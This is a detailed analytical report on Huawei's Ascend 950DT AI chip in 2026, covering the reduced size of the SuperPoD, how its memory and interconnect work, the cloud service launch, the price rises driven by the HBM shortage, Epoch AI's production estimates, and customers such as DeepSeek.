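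Mydrivers had some reason to link the two companies. Huawei said it had adapted both the 950PR and the 950DT to DeepSeek V4 by the day the model came out, according to Chow and Chen's *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*. DeepSeek said that V4's throughput would be limited until the second half of the year, when 950PR supernodes would "ship at scale". So DeepSeek wanted more Ascend hardware, but it was publicly waiting for the 950PR.

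In August DeepSeek released a finished version of V4 instead. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* describes the model as the official V4-Pro, replacing the earlier preview. The 0813 in the name evidently stands for August 13. DeepSeek was still replacing a preview of V4 that month, so the forecast of two further versions by then seems wrong about the model's development as well as its name.

DeepSeek's new release adds a module for speculative decoding, which suits a decode chip. In this technique, a small, fast component proposes several tokens and the full model checks them together. When the guesses are good, one pass through the weights yields several tokens, so the chip reads less memory per token. The technique also works on Nvidia's chips, so its inclusion isn't evidence that DeepSeek timed the release for the 950DT.

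## July to November 2026: from the August plan to a paid cloud service

Six weeks after Chen's speech, on July 17, 2026, Huawei showed the public a complete Atlas 950 SuperPoD, the main machine it had designed around the 950DT, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. It had 16 compute cabinets and 1,024 chips, according to 凤凰网科技's *华为昇腾950超节点真机亮相WAIC 2026，1024卡集群部署* (2026). Xu had announced a machine with up to 8,192 chips.

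### An eighth of the planned size

Huawei had kept using the larger number for months. A few days after Xu's speech, Huawei Cloud (2025) said it would expand its own supernode from 384 cards to 8,192. When Huawei brought the product to Europe, Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* still described a full system of 128 compute cabinets and 32 communication cabinets. In reports from the July show, 凤凰网科技 wrote that the machine could grow to 8,192 chips, while 李 (2026), in *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒”*, mentioned only 1,024.

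By September the smaller number, 1,024 cards, had become the maximum for the 950 generation, according to *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua (董 and 白, 2026). Huawei now offers the SuperPoD with 64 or 1,024 chips. According to Huawei's specification sheet, these chips are slower and have less memory than the ones Xu described.

| | Plan of September 2025 | Machine of 2026 |
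|---|---|---|
| Chips | 8,192 | 1,024 |
| Compute cabinets | 128 | 16 |
| FP8 speed per chip | 1 PFLOPS | 919 TFLOPS |
| FP8 speed in total | 8 EFLOPS | 0.94 EFLOPS |
| HBM per chip | 144 GB | 96 GB |
| HBM in total | 1,152 TB | 96 TB |
| Links per chip | 2 TB/s | 1.68 TB/s |
| Links in total | 16.3 PB/s | 1.72 PB/s |
| Latency | 2.1 microseconds | 3 microseconds |

The speed per chip is Huawei's figure for a cabinet, 58.8 PFLOPS, divided by its 64 chips. This speed matches what the fastest 950DT in the white paper would reach with 32 of its 36 matrix cores, so the SuperPoD evidently uses the 32-core version. Huawei advertises 1 EFLOPS for the whole machine, which is 0.94 rounded up.

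中财网's *昇腾950发布 加速国产超节点落地* (2026), a summary of brokers' research, lists the Ascend 950 at only 804 TFLOPS in FP8, which is the speed of the 28-core version. A SuperPoD built from those chips would deliver 0.82 EFLOPS.

The new machine delivers 498 PFLOPS in FP16, 1.7 times the 300 PFLOPS of the 384-chip SuperPoD, but it uses 2.7 times as many chips.

The reason for the smaller size is unclear. A chip shortage would explain it, since one machine of the planned size uses as many 950DTs as eight of the current ones. The change probably affects most customers little. Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on 160 of the older 910Cs, so 1,024 chips are plenty for serving a large model. The largest training runs need far more than 8,192 chips, so they would have needed several SuperPoDs even at the planned size.

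For such jobs, Xu announced the Atlas 950 SuperCluster, which joins 64 full-size SuperPoDs into a system of more than 520,000 chips. Customers would need 512 of the current machines to reach that number of chips. The SuperPoDs exchange data over Ethernet, the ordinary network of data centers. They can use either RoCE, an existing standard for reading another computer's memory over Ethernet, or UBoE, Huawei's own protocol adapted to run over Ethernet. Huawei recommends UBoE because it responds faster and needs fewer switches and optical modules.

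In July, 凤凰网科技 still gave 500,000 cards as the most the SuperCluster design can support. At the roughly 100 kW that Huawei lists for one cabinet, the compute cabinets of a full SuperCluster would draw about 820 megawatts, the output of a large power station.

### How the chips share memory

Each compute cabinet holds 64 950DTs, 16 ordinary processors and up to 12 TB of DDR5, the standard server memory. It weighs 1.7 tonnes and needs liquid cooling. In July, Huawei showed the Atlas 850E, a smaller machine that links up to 96 cards, for data centers with only air cooling.

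In a conventional cluster, a chip that needs data from another server gets it as a message. Software on the sending server packs the data and hands it to a network card, and software on the receiving server unpacks it and copies it to where the program will read it. This takes time even when the message is tiny.

UnifiedBus replaces the messages with memory semantics. All the memory in the machine shares one range of addresses, so a chip can read a number from another cabinet with the same kind of instruction it uses for its own memory. The links carry the request to the right address and bring the number back. Because the design is peer-to-peer, the request does not have to pass through an ordinary processor.

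Remote memory is still much slower than a chip's own. The 1.68 TB/s of link bandwidth counts both directions, so a chip can receive at most 0.84 TB/s from the rest of the machine, about a fifth of the 4 TB/s from its own HBM. The weights are therefore better kept in the chip's own HBM, with remote memory used for data that the chip reads less often, such as the KV cache of a user who has paused.

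Huawei advertises 256 TB for this shared memory, but the number most likely describes the range of addresses rather than the amount installed. Huawei's specification sheet lists 256 TB of "unified global memory addressing", and a 48-bit address can distinguish 2⁴⁸ bytes, which is 256 TB in binary units. The figure matches neither the chips' HBM, which totals 96 TB (it would be 144 TB with the larger version), nor the combined memory. The DDR5 adds up to another 192 TB, for a maximum of 288 TB.

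### Copper, glass and microseconds

Xu explained in 2025 why Huawei could not wire such a machine with existing cables. Copper cables carry a lot of data but can connect two cabinets at most. Optical cables reach much farther, but their modules sometimes fail or drop out briefly, and a machine that uses remote memory as if it were local cannot tolerate many interruptions.

Huawei chose optical links between the cabinets. (The chips inside one cabinet presumably communicate over copper, since Huawei mentions optical links only between cabinets.) To make them reliable, it built several protections into the protocol:

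- The hardware detects a fault on an optical path within about 100 nanoseconds and switches to another path. Huawei calls the arrangement "2+2", which probably means two working paths and two spares.
- If data gets lost, the sender transmits it again.
- A link consists of several parallel lanes, and if one lane fails, the link continues at a lower speed.

According to Xu, these measures made optical links 100 times more reliable and extended their reach beyond 200 meters. He gave no failure rates, so outsiders cannot check the reliability claim.

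Xu also promised a latency of 2.1 microseconds and said that the best existing technology, at about 3 microseconds between chips in different cabinets, was too slow. In July Huawei quoted 3 microseconds for its finished machine, which is about the latency Xu had called too slow, if both figures measure the same thing.

The two figures may not measure the same thing. 李 reports the July figure as a round-trip time, and Xu did not say whether his was. Light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel through each meter of glass fiber, so a round trip over 200 meters takes 2 microseconds before any switch or chip adds delay. A round trip of 2.1 microseconds would be possible only over shorter links. If Xu meant one direction, the July machine takes about 1.5 microseconds each way and is faster than he promised. 中财网 gives a third figure, 200 nanoseconds, which probably describes a single short connection,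 since light travels only 40 meters through fiber in that time.

Even the worst reading would add little delay for users. A model with 60 layers that exchanges data between chips twice per layer does so 120 times per token. An extra 0.9 microseconds per exchange would add about 0.1 milliseconds per token, less than 1 percent of the total if a service allows 15 milliseconds per token.

### August passes without a launch

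There is no public sign that anyone rented a 950DT from Huawei Cloud in August, either as a paying customer or in a trial. The closest thing to a launch notice came on August 25, when 中财网 reported that the Ascend 950 had been "formally released". It cited "the latest financial report" without naming a company, discussed Chinese chip stocks that might benefit, and did not mention cloud rental. The memory bandwidth it gave, up to 4 TB/s, is that of the 950DT, but Huawei had been selling the 950PR since March, so the release of "the Ascend 950" does not show that the 950DT had launched on Huawei Cloud.

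Zhou Yuefeng, Huawei Cloud's chief executive, said at Huawei Connect on September 18 that the company would open its Ascend 950 cluster service commercially in China on September 30 and abroad on November 30. Some headlines implied that the service was already available. 东方财富网's *华为灵衢昇腾950智算集群服务全球上线* (2026) describes it as "launched globally" but gives the same two dates for commercial use. Huawei probably would not have announced future dates if customers had been renting the service since August.

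Huawei therefore missed Chen's date by a month, if "officially launched" meant a service that customers could pay for. It may have met the date in a weaker sense, by installing the chips or letting a few selected customers try them, and there are two hints that it did.

Wang Tao, Huawei's rotating chairman at the time, said on September 17 that Ascend 950 SuperPoDs had begun commercial use at scale, according to 钛媒体's *华为汪涛：昇腾超节点部署超过1000套，昇腾950超节点已规模商用* (2026). Huawei must have delivered some of these machines by then, possibly in August. Wang also said that Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 SuperPoDs, but that total includes the older 384-chip model, of which Huawei had already deployed more than 750 by July. He did not say how many were Ascend 950 models or whether any of them were in Huawei Cloud's own data centers.

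The other hint is Zhou's claim that the service can keep a training job running for 40 days. If Huawei measured this on the new chips before he spoke, the run must have started by August 9. But TechNode describes a recovery mechanism "designed to sustain" such a run, and 东方财富网 writes that the service "can guarantee" it. Both wordings would fit a design target or experience with older chips just as well.

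Huawei was slightly ahead of its 2025 roadmap. Xu had promised the 950DT and its SuperPoD for the fourth quarter, and the cloud service opened in China on the last day of the third quarter.

### What opened in September and November

Both openings went ahead on the dates Zhou had announced, according to TechNode. Its article *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) describes the underlying system as a cluster of 1,024 cards with up to 1 EFLOPS in FP8 and 2 EFLOPS in FP4, the same figures Huawei had given for the SuperPoD in July. Huawei said customers could train large models on it from start to finish without further adapting them to the cluster.

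Huawei can open the service to overseas customers without installing chips abroad. A customer in another country can send its data to a data center in China and get the results back, though the delay is longer and the data is processed under Chinese law. Zhou promised service to overseas markets, which Huawei could provide with chips in China or abroad.

Huawei Cloud will not offer CMS, a storage system that Zhou also presented, until the first quarter of 2027, according to 华尔街见闻's *华为周跃峰：昇腾950智算集群将于9月30日启用* (2026). CMS is meant to give AI agents petabytes of memory for long tasks. 环球网's *华为云企业级AI产品全面落地 昇腾950智算集群服务9月底商用* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that it holds twice as much as comparable products and delivers data 50 percent faster. In June, Huawei had described a similar system as a place to keep KV caches, according to Converge Digest's *Huawei Cloud Unveils Agentic AI Infrastructure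 Stack* (2026). Storing them there would be especially useful with the 96 GB chips.

### Does the service run on the 950DT?

Reports of both openings call the chip only "Ascend 950", which could mean either the 950DT or the 950PR. Neither the advertised speed nor the word "supernode" shows which one it is. The fastest 950PR also reaches 919 TFLOPS in FP8. Xu said the 950PR would come in SuperPoD servers too, and DeepSeek was waiting for supernodes with that chip.

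The match with the Atlas 950 SuperPoD is better evidence. The service has the same number of cards and the same range of memory addresses, and Huawei lists only the 950DT for that machine. Another 1,024-chip, liquid-cooled cluster, which Huawei and China Telecom opened in Shanghai in September, also uses the 950DT, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. Huawei advertises the cloud service for long training runs, and the 950DT is its training chip.

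The service very probably runs on the 950DT, at least for training. For inference, Huawei may combine the 950DT with the 950PR and call both "Ascend 950". A customer could check with a short test, because a program that only reads memory would run about 2.5 times as fast on a 950DT as on a 950PR.

### Forty days of training

Recovery from failures matters in training because all the chips must combine their results after each step before any of them can continue. If one chip fails, the rest wait until the operator replaces it and loads the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state.

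Zhou's claim of 40 days' "stable operation" must allow for failures from which the job recovers, because 40 days without any failure would be hard to believe. For a cluster of 1,024 chips to average 40 days between failures, each chip would have to fail only once in 112 years, even if no cable, power supply or ordinary processor ever broke.

According to 环球网, the service monitors every part of the system and has five levels of recovery, which the report does not list. Such systems generally start with the least disruptive repair, resending lost data or switching to another link. If that fails, they restart a single process or move its work to a spare chip, and they reload the whole job only as a last resort.

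Huawei says that training resumes within 10 minutes of a failure. With one failure a day, a 40-day run would lose 400 minutes, or 0.7 percent of its time. The loss is larger if the job has to go back to a checkpoint, because the chips must also repeat the work done since the last save. If the job saves every hour, they repeat half an hour of work on average, and the total loss rises to 2.8 percent. This is tolerable, and much better than having engineers restart the job by hand.

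The claim omits the size of the cluster. Keeping 64 chips running for 40 days is fairly easy, but a cluster of 10,000 would have failures more than 150 times as often. Yinwang's engineer had already given the same 10-minute recovery time in June, when Huawei's large clusters must have consisted mostly of older chips. The quick recovery therefore seems to come from Huawei Cloud's software, which the company has carried over to the 950.

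### Twenty percent more than what?

Zhou also said that the service produces 20 percent more tokens than the previous generation. 环球网 describes the gain as token throughput and attributes it to better scheduling, caching and algorithms, while 华尔街见闻 reports that "inference efficiency" rose by at least 20 percent, which could also refer to cost or electricity use.

Zhou was most likely comparing the output per chip, or the output of clusters with equal numbers of chips, rather than that of whole SuperPoDs. The new SuperPoD has 2.7 times as many chips as the old one, so if it produced only 20 percent more tokens, each chip would produce less than half as many tokens as a 910C.

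That reading fits Huawei's earlier forecast. Xu said in 2025 that a full Atlas 950 SuperPoD would generate 19.6 million tokens per second, 26.5 times as many as the 384-chip machine. The SuperPoD was to have 21.3 times as many chips, so each chip would produce about 24 percent more. His figures work out to 2,393 tokens per second for a 950DT and 1,926 for a 910C. The 910C figure is almost the same as the 1,943 that Zuo and colleagues had measured.

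But the older chip, the 910C, had already improved by then. Three weeks before Xu's speech, Huawei Cloud said that its 384-chip system had reached up to 2,400 tokens per second per chip, with a wait of 50 milliseconds per token (张, *华为云Tokens服务接入384超节点*). If the two figures refer to similar models, better software had brought the 910C to the speed that Xu was about to forecast for its successor. Zhou's baseline therefore matters. A 20 percent gain over 2,400 would be 2,880 tokens per second, while the same gain over Xu's implied baseline would be about 2,310, less than the old system's best result. Both are far below the 5,000 per card that Huawei advertised in June for an unnamed chip and model.

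A gain of 20 percent is small enough to be believable. The 950DT reads its memory 25 percent faster than the 910C, which alone could account for the whole improvement in decode. If scheduling, caching and algorithms also contributed, something else must have slowed the chip. Possible causes are its smaller memory (96 GB instead of 128), which forces smaller batches, and immature software for the new design. Huawei could separate these effects by publishing results for both chips with the same model, number format and waiting time.

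Zhou's reported remarks include no comparison of training speed. Xu had forecast that the full-size SuperPoD would train 17 times as fast as the 384-chip machine. It has 21.3 times as many chips, so each 950DT would process about 20 percent fewer training tokens per second than a 910C. Xu's forecast was for the chip he announced, which was faster and had more memory than the version Huawei now puts in the SuperPoD.

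## September to November 2026: memory shortage, price rises and how many chips can be made

Huawei was quoting buyers sharply higher prices for the 950DT while Huawei Cloud was preparing to rent it out. By September 10, 2026, the indicated price of one card had risen above 250,000 yuan ($37,255), according to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Three months earlier, Chen had promised carmakers a stable supply of computing power.

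### Two accounts of the same increase

Reuters' sources put the price rise at 20 to 50 percent in two months, depending on contract terms. Bloomberg reported a rise of about 60 percent in three months, according to RT en Español's *Huawei aumenta el precio de sus chips de IA más avanzados* (2026).

Reuters and Bloomberg both put the increased price at roughly 250,000 yuan and differ only on the starting price. The Reuters percentages imply a price of 167,000 to 208,000 yuan in July, and Bloomberg's implies about 156,000 yuan in June. Both could be right if the price was already rising in early summer. These were quotes for a card that Huawei planned to deliver in the fourth quarter, and neither report includes a price that a customer paid or specifies the version of the 950DT.

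Other Chinese chip designers were charging more too. Cambricon raised its quotes for its next chip, tentatively called the 690, by 20 to 30 percent in two months, and the smaller companies MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX made similar increases. The news site Guancha reported that Cambricon had told a Chinese newspaper that it had published no news of a price rise and that investors should rely on its official announcements. This statement doesn't rule out higher quotes to individual customers.

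Huawei's older cards also became more expensive. Since the start of the year, the 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000, and the 910C from about 90,000 to more than 110,000.

Reuters attributes the increases mainly to HBM, which makes up a large share of an accelerator's production cost. Chinese companies increasingly buy it on the grey market, typically for several times what buyers elsewhere pay. But HBM can't be the whole explanation. The 950PR probably contains none, yet its price rose by about a third, compared with 22 percent for the 910C, which has eight stacks. Other kinds of DRAM were also scarce, and the American manufacturer Micron said in June that it expected memory to stay scarce beyond 2027.

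Demand also pushed prices up. RT en Español reports that Huawei had more orders than it could fill and gave priority to leading Chinese technology companies. Iluvatar sent chips it had set aside for its own use to ByteDance, the developer of TikTok.

A 950DT now costs about three times as much as a 950PR, although both use the same compute dies. Most of the difference, about 170,000 yuan or $25,000, must therefore come from the faster memory and its scarcity.

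### Less bandwidth for the money

Epoch AI found no authoritative price for the 950DT and assumed $20,000, not far below the roughly $23,300 that Bloomberg's figures imply for June. At $20,000, the chip provides 0.10 TFLOPS of FP4 compute per dollar (from 2 PFLOPS) and 0.20 GB/s of memory bandwidth per dollar (from 4 TB/s).

At the September price of $37,255, the 950DT provides 0.054 TFLOPS and 0.11 GB/s of bandwidth per dollar, 46 percent less of each than at the earlier price. Epoch AI had found that the chip matched Nvidia's B300 in bandwidth per dollar, but it no longer does at the new price.

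The comparison with Huawei's own cards is even less favourable. The table converts the September prices at the same exchange rate and uses the 112 GB version of the 950PR found in the Atlas 350 card.

| Card | Price | Memory bandwidth | Bandwidth per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | $16,400 | 3.2 TB/s | 0.20 GB/s |
| 950PR | $11,900 | 1.4 TB/s | 0.12 GB/s |
| 950DT, Epoch AI's assumption | $20,000 | 4 TB/s | 0.20 GB/s |
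| 950DT, September quote | $37,255 | 4 TB/s | 0.11 GB/s |

Reuters gives only minimum prices, so the 950DT's small disadvantage against the 950PR means little, but the 910C's lead is too large to dismiss. A customer who mainly needs total memory bandwidth and can still get 910Cs would do better with the older chip.

Buyers still have reasons to pay more for the 950DT. A single user gets tokens faster when each chip reads its memory faster, and the 950DT's links are about 2.5 times as fast as the 910C's. Buyers also need fewer chips to reach a given total bandwidth, which saves on servers and cabling.

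### Customers asked to find their own HBM

In November 2026, The Information reported that Huawei had asked some customers to obtain their own HBM for the Ascend 960DT, the 950DT's successor (Stan, 2026, *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says*). Samsung and SK Hynix, whose memory the 960DT will reportedly use, said they follow the export rules, and SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020.

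The report relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no quantities. It does not show that Huawei made the same request for the 950DT, but it suggests that the company was not counting on Chinese HBM for its next generation either.

A customer who supplies the memory takes on a large and unpredictable cost. A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that one unit of HBM3E, the generation after HBM3, cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is one stack, the four stacks that a 950DT needs would cost $16,000, or 43 percent of the card's September price. Huawei may pay much less for memory from Chinese suppliers, but after an increase this large, HBM could plausibly add $10,000 or more to the price of a card.

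### How Epoch AI gets from memory to chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Epoch matches each chip to the memory it can use, estimates how much of that memory Huawei can get, and divides by the amount each chip needs.

| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Low-power DRAM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
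| 910C | Stockpile of Samsung HBM | 430,000 |
| 950DT, 96 GB | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT, 96 GB | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The 950PR figure, half of the 1.5 million, is a Huawei target reported by Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI considers it plausible given CXMT's output of low-power DRAM.

For the 910C, Epoch AI works out how much of the stockpile is left:

1. Chinese companies had about 13 million stacks of 16 GB before the American controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent went to Huawei, which makes 10.4 million.
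2. In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, which together contain 6.1 million stacks. Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of the memory is lost in packaging, so Huawei used up about 7.6 million.
3. The remaining 2.8 million stacks, after the same losses, are enough for 280,000 910Cs.
4. Smuggled HBM went into some of the 910Cs that Huawei made in 2025. This left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips in 2026, for a total of 430,000.

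The stockpiled memory is too slow for the 950DT, so Epoch AI has to estimate new supply. It starts from a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Epoch AI assumes a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished Ascend chip, so wafers started after July come too late for 2026.

These two timing details reduce the estimate to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be. If monthly wafer starts rise in a straight line, CXMT starts about 86,000 HBM wafers from January through July, compared with 360,000 in a full year at 30,000 a month.

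Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, and that XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT. After manufacturing losses, this would be enough for about 240,000 chips.

All of these are 96 GB versions of the 950DT. Huawei's documentation lists four HBM stacks for the chip, and Epoch AI thinks each stack in the 96 GB version has eight DRAM dies instead of 12. Epoch AI rules out 144 GB chips sold with one faulty stack, because three working stacks would hold 108 GB and deliver only 3 TB/s. Eight-die stacks are also easier for CXMT to make. Huawei's specifications support the assumption, as they list 96 GB per chip for both the SuperPoD and the Atlas 650E server.

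### How uncertain the estimate is

The estimate of smuggled HBM is the weakest part of the model, and Epoch AI calls it highly speculative. Epoch AI derives the quantity from unusual increases in two distributors' revenue, assuming a price of $15 per GB. At $30 per GB, the same revenue would correspond to half as much memory, enough for 40,000 chips instead of 80,000. The Shenzhen broker's price of $4,000 would be $167 per GB for a 24 GB stack. The distributors presumably received far less than that, but $15 may be too low for 2026.

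The total could also be well above 1.5 million. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Huawei's computing output is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's. The top of its range is 6 percent, though part of that range reflects uncertainty about Nvidia.

Epoch AI supports its total by citing a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend units in 2026. The agreement between the two figures is weaker evidence than it appears, because the 750,000 950PRs in Epoch AI's total also come from Huawei's plans. The 1.5 million figure doesn't show how many of the chips are 950DTs.

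The supply of logic dies could limit production to fewer chips than memory would. Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million chips would need three million compute dies, at two per chip. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies for all its Ascend products. That would be enough for only 800,000 chips. But the 950's dies are smaller than the 910C's, so Epoch AI's total would take only a third to a half more silicon than the reported plan.

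Patel and colleagues thought SMIC could make several million Ascend dies a year with modest improvements in yield. Huawei's request to customers for HBM also suggests that memory is the bottleneck, since the company would have little reason to ask if it expected to run out of logic dies first. Epoch AI also assumes that memory is the limit, and says its figures would be upper limits if logic or packaging ran short.

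The 950DT makes up a smaller share of the computing power than of the chip count. Epoch AI converts the 1.5 million chips into the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, based on rated computing power. A 950DT counts as about half an H100 and a 910C as about 0.8, so the 320,000 950DTs add roughly 160,000 H100-equivalents and the 430,000 older chips about 350,000. The 950DT's share of memory bandwidth is larger, at a third of the total from a fifth of the chips.

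### What Huawei has said about supply

Huawei's public statements are too vague for these numbers to be tested directly. The company has not named the maker of the 950DT's memory, and Wang did not say in September how many Ascend 950 SuperPoDs were in use.

Huawei's forecast of about $12 billion in AI chip revenue for 2026 provides a rough check on Epoch AI's chip estimate. At the prices Reuters gives for the start of the year, the 950PRs and 910Cs in that estimate would alone bring in $12.5 billion, and the 950DTs would add at least $7 billion.

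The forecast may be out of date, or Huawei may receive much less per card than the prices reported in the press. In 2025, Huawei earned $7.5 billion from AI chips and shipped about 812,000 cards, or about $9,200 per card, while a 910C cost about $13,400 at the start of 2026. Some of the 2025 cards were cheaper 910Bs, and distributors may keep part of the price. If Huawei's income per card is similarly below the reported prices in 2026, the forecast and Epoch AI's estimate are fairly close.

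### CXMT's output arrives late

The 240,000 950DTs with Chinese memory would contain 960,000 HBM stacks. It is doubtful that Chinese manufacturers delivered that many in time.

CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities by late August, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* calls this risk production, in which a manufacturer runs wafers before fully proving the process. The article says mass production could follow in 2027.

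Two months later, CXMT was still sending samples to chip designers and expected to start limited production by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). On November 25, Downing's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) said that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet. By December 7, CXMT had started limited production, according to EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (2026).

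Only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E output met specifications, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, Reuters reported. CXMT therefore needs 2.3 to 3.5 times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same number of good chips. It has sent customers a second version with changes meant to improve yield. Its HBM3E will probably cost more than foreign HBM3E normally does, but Chinese chip companies are so short of HBM that they want it anyway.

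Epoch AI seems to have allowed for yields this low. Its figure of 240,000 chips would require 7.7 million DRAM dies, or about 105 from each of the roughly 73,000 wafers that would go to Huawei. A wafer has room for around 700 dies of 100 mm², approximately the area of an HBM stack, so about 15 percent of the dies would end up in finished 950DTs.

The timing of Epoch AI's estimate is harder to reconcile with the reports. The estimate depends on wafers that CXMT started by July, while the reports describe small-scale HBM3E production in August and samples in October. CXMT may have supplied Huawei with older HBM3 before then, since it had planned to produce HBM3 in volume in 2026. But Downing's statement covers all HBM, and nearly a million stacks would surely count as volume production.

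CXMT's memory may also be too slow for the 950DT. One of Reuters' sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests. Four stacks of standard HBM3 would fall short of the 950DT's 4 TB/s memory bandwidth.

Huawei also has to compete for CXMT's memory. EconoTimes names Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head as recipients of the October samples. Cambricon's 690 has 196 GB of HBM3, according to a broker's report cited by Guancha, so each one uses about as much memory as two 96 GB 950DTs. Epoch AI's assumption that Huawei gets three quarters of CXMT's HBM may therefore be too high.

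The launch of the cloud service doesn't show whether Huawei has a large Chinese supplier of memory stacks. A cluster of 1,024 chips needs only 4,096 stacks, and Huawei could have found that many without such a supplier.

If no Chinese HBM reached the 950DT in 2026, Epoch AI's estimate would fall from 320,000 chips to the 80,000 that could be made with smuggled memory. According to TrendForce, DeepSeek alone reportedly plans to install at least 160,000, twice the lower estimate.

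## Who is using the chip, and the export rules around it

DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs, which would make it the chip's largest known customer, but its data center may not open until late 2027. The clusters running in 2026 are far smaller. Customers outside China can already rent the chip, though US export rules make this legally risky.

| Place | Status in early December 2026 | Reported size |
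|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, with China Telecom | Running since September | Up to 1,024 chips |
| Huawei Cloud | Open in China since September 30 and abroad since November 30 | Clusters of 1,024 chips |
| Shantou | Running since mid-November | 1 billion yuan |
| DeepSeek's site in Inner Mongolia | Planned | At least 160,000 chips |
| South Korean cloud company | Unconfirmed order | 2,000 chips |
| Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Colombia | Reported investment plans | Unknown |

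### How DeepSeek V4 came to run on Huawei's chips

DeepSeek started preparing V4 for Chinese hardware well before releasing the model in spring 2026. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026) reports that it spent months rewriting parts of the code with Huawei and another Chinese chip designer. *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei* reports that it also let Chinese chipmakers test V4's performance before US chipmakers could. This gave Huawei time to fix slow operations before customers began using the model.

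The Reuters headline makes a slightly stronger claim than the original report. In *DeepSeek's New AI Model Will Be a Victory for Huawei*, Liu wrote that V4 would "be able to run" on Huawei's latest chips, which leaves open how much of DeepSeek's own service uses them. According to TrendForce, V4 was running on the Ascend 950 by June. None of these reports gives V4's speed on the 950PR or the 950DT.

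The largest version of DeepSeek's V4 is too big for a single Atlas 650E, Huawei's eight-chip server. Its 1.6 trillion parameters would take up about 850 GB even if DeepSeek stored all of them in four bits each, with a shared scale for every 32 parameters, and the server has only 768 GB of HBM. An operator therefore needs several servers or part of a SuperPoD to run it.

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei chips before V4 came out, because they wanted to offer the model through their cloud services and build it into their own applications. Digital Today reports that these orders raised the price of the 950PR, so they are weak evidence of demand for the 950DT.

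DeepSeek probably did much of V4's training on Nvidia chips. In December 2025, The Information reported that the company had used smuggled Blackwell chips to develop an upcoming model, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). The Information's unnamed sources said suppliers had first installed the chips in data centers in countries where Nvidia could sell them, then taken them apart and shipped them to China. Bloomberg does not name the model, but V4 was DeepSeek's next major release.

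In June 2026, the Shenzhen government said that a Huawei-led team had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). Post-training adjusts a finished base model for particular uses and usually takes far less computing than the original training. The team updated all the model's weights, which is harder than training a small add-on because the chips have to hold gradients and other data for every weight. Because the 910C is an older chip, the result doesn't show how well the 950DT handles training.

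### DeepSeek's plan for Inner Mongolia

In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek wants them for inference and has no current plans to train on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). This is the largest reported order for the 950DT, which is Huawei's training chip but also has fast memory suited to decode.

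The site is in Ulanqab and should eventually draw about a gigawatt. It could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. That article also cites Bloomberg but says nobody has disclosed the chip model or the size of the order. The article may draw on an earlier Bloomberg report, or it may mean that neither company has announced these details. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan, and the figure of 160,000 comes from unnamed people.

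At 64 chips per cabinet, 160,000 chips would fill 2,500 compute cabinets, or about 156 SuperPoDs. At roughly 100 kW each, the cabinets would draw about 250 megawatts, a quarter of the site's planned power. That is consistent with TechNode's report that the chips would account for only part of the site's eventual capacity.

Such an order would cost 40 billion yuan (about $6 billion) at the September price of 250,000 yuan per card, though a customer this large would probably pay less. It would also take half of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI estimates Huawei will make in 2026. Component shortages could stretch deliveries over more than a year, according to *DeepSeek планирует получить от Huawei 160 тыс. ИИ-чипов* (Сергеева, 2026). DeepSeek can wait for most of the chips because the building won't be ready before late 2027.

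### The clusters in Shanghai and Shantou

In September, Huawei and the state-owned operator China Telecom opened a liquid-cooled 950DT cluster in Shanghai. It can hold up to 1,024 chips, but ServerNews doesn't give the number installed.

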